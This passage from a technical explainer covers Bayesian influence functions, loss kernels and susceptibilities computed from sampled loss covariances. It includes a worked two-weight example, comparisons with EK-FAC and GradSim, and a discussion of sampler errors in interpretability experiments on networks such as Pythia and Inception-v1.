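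To see this in the two-weight valley, suppose the network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the loss is half the squared error. The training set has six copies of input A, which is (1, 1) with target 1, and six of input B, which is (1, 1) with target −1. The average loss is then (w₁ + w₂)²/2 plus a constant, and with twelve examples and β = 1, nβ = 12. Input C, which is (1, 0) with target 1, is not in the training set. At the trained weights (0, 0), the loss gradients are (−1, −1) for A, (1, 1) for B and (−1, 0) for C.

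| Pair of losses | From the loose direction (variance 1) | From the stiff direction (variance 0.04) | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A and B | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C and C | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The top eigenvector accounts for 96% of the variance of the weights but contributes nothing to the covariances between training losses. The loss on input C, however, depends only on w₁, which the training data don't determine. Loose directions can therefore greatly affect the loss on inputs unlike those in the training set.

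The exact covariance of A and B is −0.0768. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, derive the next term of the expansion for a Gaussian posterior. It is tr(HᵢΣHⱼΣ)/2, where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on input i. For A and B, it equals the missing 0.0032. If a network fits an example exactly, the gradient of its squared error is zero, so this term is the leading one.

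Multiplying the average variance of the training losses by nβ also gives the effective number of parameters. In the example, this is 12 × 0.08 = 0.96, the same as d − γ tr Σ = 2 − 1.04. The two formulas agree to first order when the average squared slope along each eigenvector equals the curvature, which is true for a negative log-probability if the predicted probabilities match the data. A direction with curvature h then adds h/(nβh + γ) to the average variance. Outside quadratic basins, Adam and colleagues relate the sum of these variances to the singular fluctuation, a quantity from singular learning theory that measures the expected gap between training and test error.

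### Influence functions

Since the 1970s, statisticians have used influence functions to estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for more. If H is the Hessian of the average loss over n examples, the summed loss has Hessian nH. Adding ε to the weight of example i moves the minimum by about −ε(nH)⁻¹gᵢ, which changes the loss on input j by −ε gⱼᵀ(nH)⁻¹gᵢ. The coefficient of ε is the classical influence function.

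This requires an invertible Hessian, which neural networks generally lack. The usual remedy, called damping, is to add a multiple of the identity matrix:

damped influence = −gⱼᵀ(nH + γI)⁻¹gᵢ.

When β = 1, the matrix (nH + γI)⁻¹ in the damped influence function is the quadratic approximation to Σ. The influence function therefore equals minus the first-order covariance of the two losses, with the localisation strength γ as the damping. In the example, counting one copy of A twice should raise the loss on B by about 0.08.

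A Bayesian influence function replaces the loss at the minimum with the average loss over the posterior. If example i has weight bᵢ, the posterior contains the factor exp(−bᵢℓᵢ(w)), and the derivative of the average of ℓⱼ with respect to bᵢ is exactly −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ). This formula doesn't require a Hessian or assume that the loss is quadratic. Kreer and colleagues apply the function to the local posterior so that it describes one trained network. The function predicts how the posterior average would change, and only experiments can show whether retraining would have the same effect.

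### Recording losses instead of weights

Bayesian influence functions and the loss kernel both avoid forming Σ. At each draw, the program runs the network on the same N inputs and records the loss on each. After K draws, it calculates covariances from the resulting K × N table of losses. Kreer and colleagues use the covariances between losses on training examples and losses on queries, the inputs whose losses they want to explain. Adam and colleagues' loss kernel is the full N × N covariance matrix for any set of inputs, which they usually convert to correlations. Version 2.0 of *DevInterp* is built around quantities of this kind.

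The table compares storage in float32 for 400 draws and 10,000 inputs. The smaller network is the image classifier that Kreer and colleagues tested, and the larger is the language model Pythia-2.8B.

| Stored quantity | 1.97 million weights | 2.8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight covariance matrix Σ | 15.6 TB | 31 million TB |
| Saved draws | 3.2 GB | 4.5 TB |
| Saved losses | 0.016 GB | 0.016 GB |
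| Loss covariance matrix | 0.4 GB | 0.4 GB |

The main constraint is time, because the network must process all N inputs at every draw. Adam and colleagues computed one kernel from 7,500 draws and 10,000 images, which required 75 million evaluations and took three hours on four A100 GPUs.

Kreer and colleagues compared the speed of their Bayesian method with that of EK-FAC, a leading approximation to classical influence functions that represents each layer's curvature by products of smaller matrices. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the small image classifier. On the largest Pythia models they tested, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster. Fitting the curvature takes most of EK-FAC's running time, but EK-FAC can reuse the result, so its disadvantage shrinks as the number of queries grows.

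### Testing the loss kernel

When a network performs two tasks with separate weights, the total loss is a sum of two terms with no weights in common, so the local posterior is a product of two independent distributions. In the loss kernel, the covariance between a loss on one task and a loss on the other is therefore exactly zero.

Adam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer trained to add and divide modulo 97. Each operation had its own set of tokens, to encourage separate mechanisms. After the network reached perfect training accuracy, they ran 30 chains of 800 draws each and recorded the losses on 5,000 addition problems and 5,000 division problems. Covariances between the two tasks clustered tightly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. A two-dimensional map of the correlations showed one cluster for addition, one for division, and a small third cluster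 for division problems with a numerator of zero.

This agrees with the prediction, but Adam and colleagues don't know whether the network uses separate weights. Two losses can depend on the same weights and still have zero covariance if gᵢᵀΣgⱼ is zero.

They also trained Inception-v1, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs after giving 1,000 of them wrong labels. The network had to memorise these images because their labels didn't fit the features it had learned from the others. The mislabelled images' losses had an average variance of 2.138 across the draws, compared with 1.112 for the rest. When a mislabelled image was compared with a correctly labelled one, the mislabelled image had the higher variance about 96% of the time. This is good evidence that loss variance can detect memorisation, although ranking the images by their losses at the trained weights might work too and would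 need no sampling.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

Kreer and colleagues tested whether Bayesian influence functions could predict the effect of changing the training data. They trained a ResNet-9 classifier on CIFAR-10 and estimated the influence of its training images on the losses of 10,000 test images, using four chains of 100 draws. They then trained 100 new networks on random subsets of the training images and predicted each network's loss on a test image by summing the influences of the images in its subset. They scored each method by the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, averaged over the retrained networks, and repeated the experiment five times.

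The Bayesian method and EK-FAC scored about equally well, with the Bayesian method slightly ahead when the set of training images under study was small and EK-FAC slightly ahead when it was large. Both consistently beat GradSim, which uses the inner product gᵢᵀgⱼ, the first-order formula with Σ replaced by the identity matrix. The sampled covariances must therefore have contained useful information beyond the gradients. However, every method's scores varied substantially between repetitions. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

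The results were worse when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Pythia-14M, on Wikipedia text. The Bayesian method scored 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for GradSim. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain, but 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. Sampling seems to have added more noise than information about the loss. Kreer and colleagues also attribute the gap to the sampler and expect better settings to close it.

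### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how one component of a network responds to a change in the data. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the method for neural networks, using a transformer with 3 million weights. For a token y that follows a context x, a component's susceptibility is minus the covariance between the loss when only that component's weights vary and the amount by which the loss on y exceeds the average loss. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated susceptibilities for every attention head in Pythia-14M and 780,000 tokens in context. Tokens with similar susceptibilities formed 510 clusters, such as opening brackets in functions and words that start sentences. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a method based on a network's internal activations, had found in the larger Pythia-70M.

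Retraining provides stronger evidence. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* studies a transformer that generates 16 × 16 grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. The part of the susceptibility due to sites needed to complete a path suggested that the model would learn about paths more easily from sparser grids. New models trained on more of the sparse grids learned to generate paths faster, and those trained on more of the dense grids learned more slowly. The loss and the size of its gradient did not predict this as clearly. The experiment did not systematically test whether the susceptibilities depend on the sampler's settings.

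### Sampler errors and missing directions

Loss covariances are less sensitive than Σ to sampling errors in unused directions. No training loss has a slope along these directions, so a wrong variance there has no effect on the loss covariances to first order. For the same reason, the query-key and ReLU symmetries don't produce spurious loss covariances as long as the draws stay close to w*. Errors in every other direction still affect the loss covariances. If the chains leave the neighbourhood of the trained weights, as they did in Ji and colleagues' tests of Pythia-1B, the recorded losses are those of a different model.

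Loss covariances can also look meaningful when the samples contain almost no information about the loss landscape. If localisation outweighs the data in nearly every direction, Σ is close to I/γ, and the first-order formula reduces to gᵢᵀgⱼ/γ. Similar inputs often have similar gradients, so the covariances can still look sensible. Adam and colleagues' main ImageNet kernel used nβ = 20 and γ = 4,000, so the data outweighed localisation only in directions with a curvature above 200. They found that images with highly correlated losses tended to share colours when γ was low and categories when it was high, and that the kernel stabilised as γ rose. We would expect this if the kernel was approaching plain gradient similarity. Comparing the kernel with gᵢᵀgⱼ for a few hundred images would test this explanation.

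Noise in the last layer is a more specific problem because it can raise or lower the losses of all images with the same label together. Adam and colleagues could recover the labels perfectly by running SGLD for ten steps on an untrained network, so they removed links between images with the same label before drawing their ImageNet map.

Unrelated losses can also correlate by chance. With 200 effective draws, the correlation between two such losses has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The highest of 10,000 such correlations would be around 0.27, so an image can appear to have a close neighbour when it has none.

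Even a perfect loss covariance matrix doesn't identify directions in weight space. In the two-weight example, multiplying the variance along the valley floor by 1,000 would leave every covariance between A and B unchanged to first order. To find a direction, a researcher can also record the covariance between each weight and the loss on one input. To first order, this gives the vector Σgᵢ, which points across the valley for A (−0.04, −0.04) and mostly along it for C (−0.52, 0.48). This requires storing only d numbers per input, but the estimate is noisy. If localisation controls most directions, the noise is about √(d/K) times as large as the signal for K independent draws. The ratio is about 30 for a million weights and 1,000 draws, so the method is practical only for small parts of a network.
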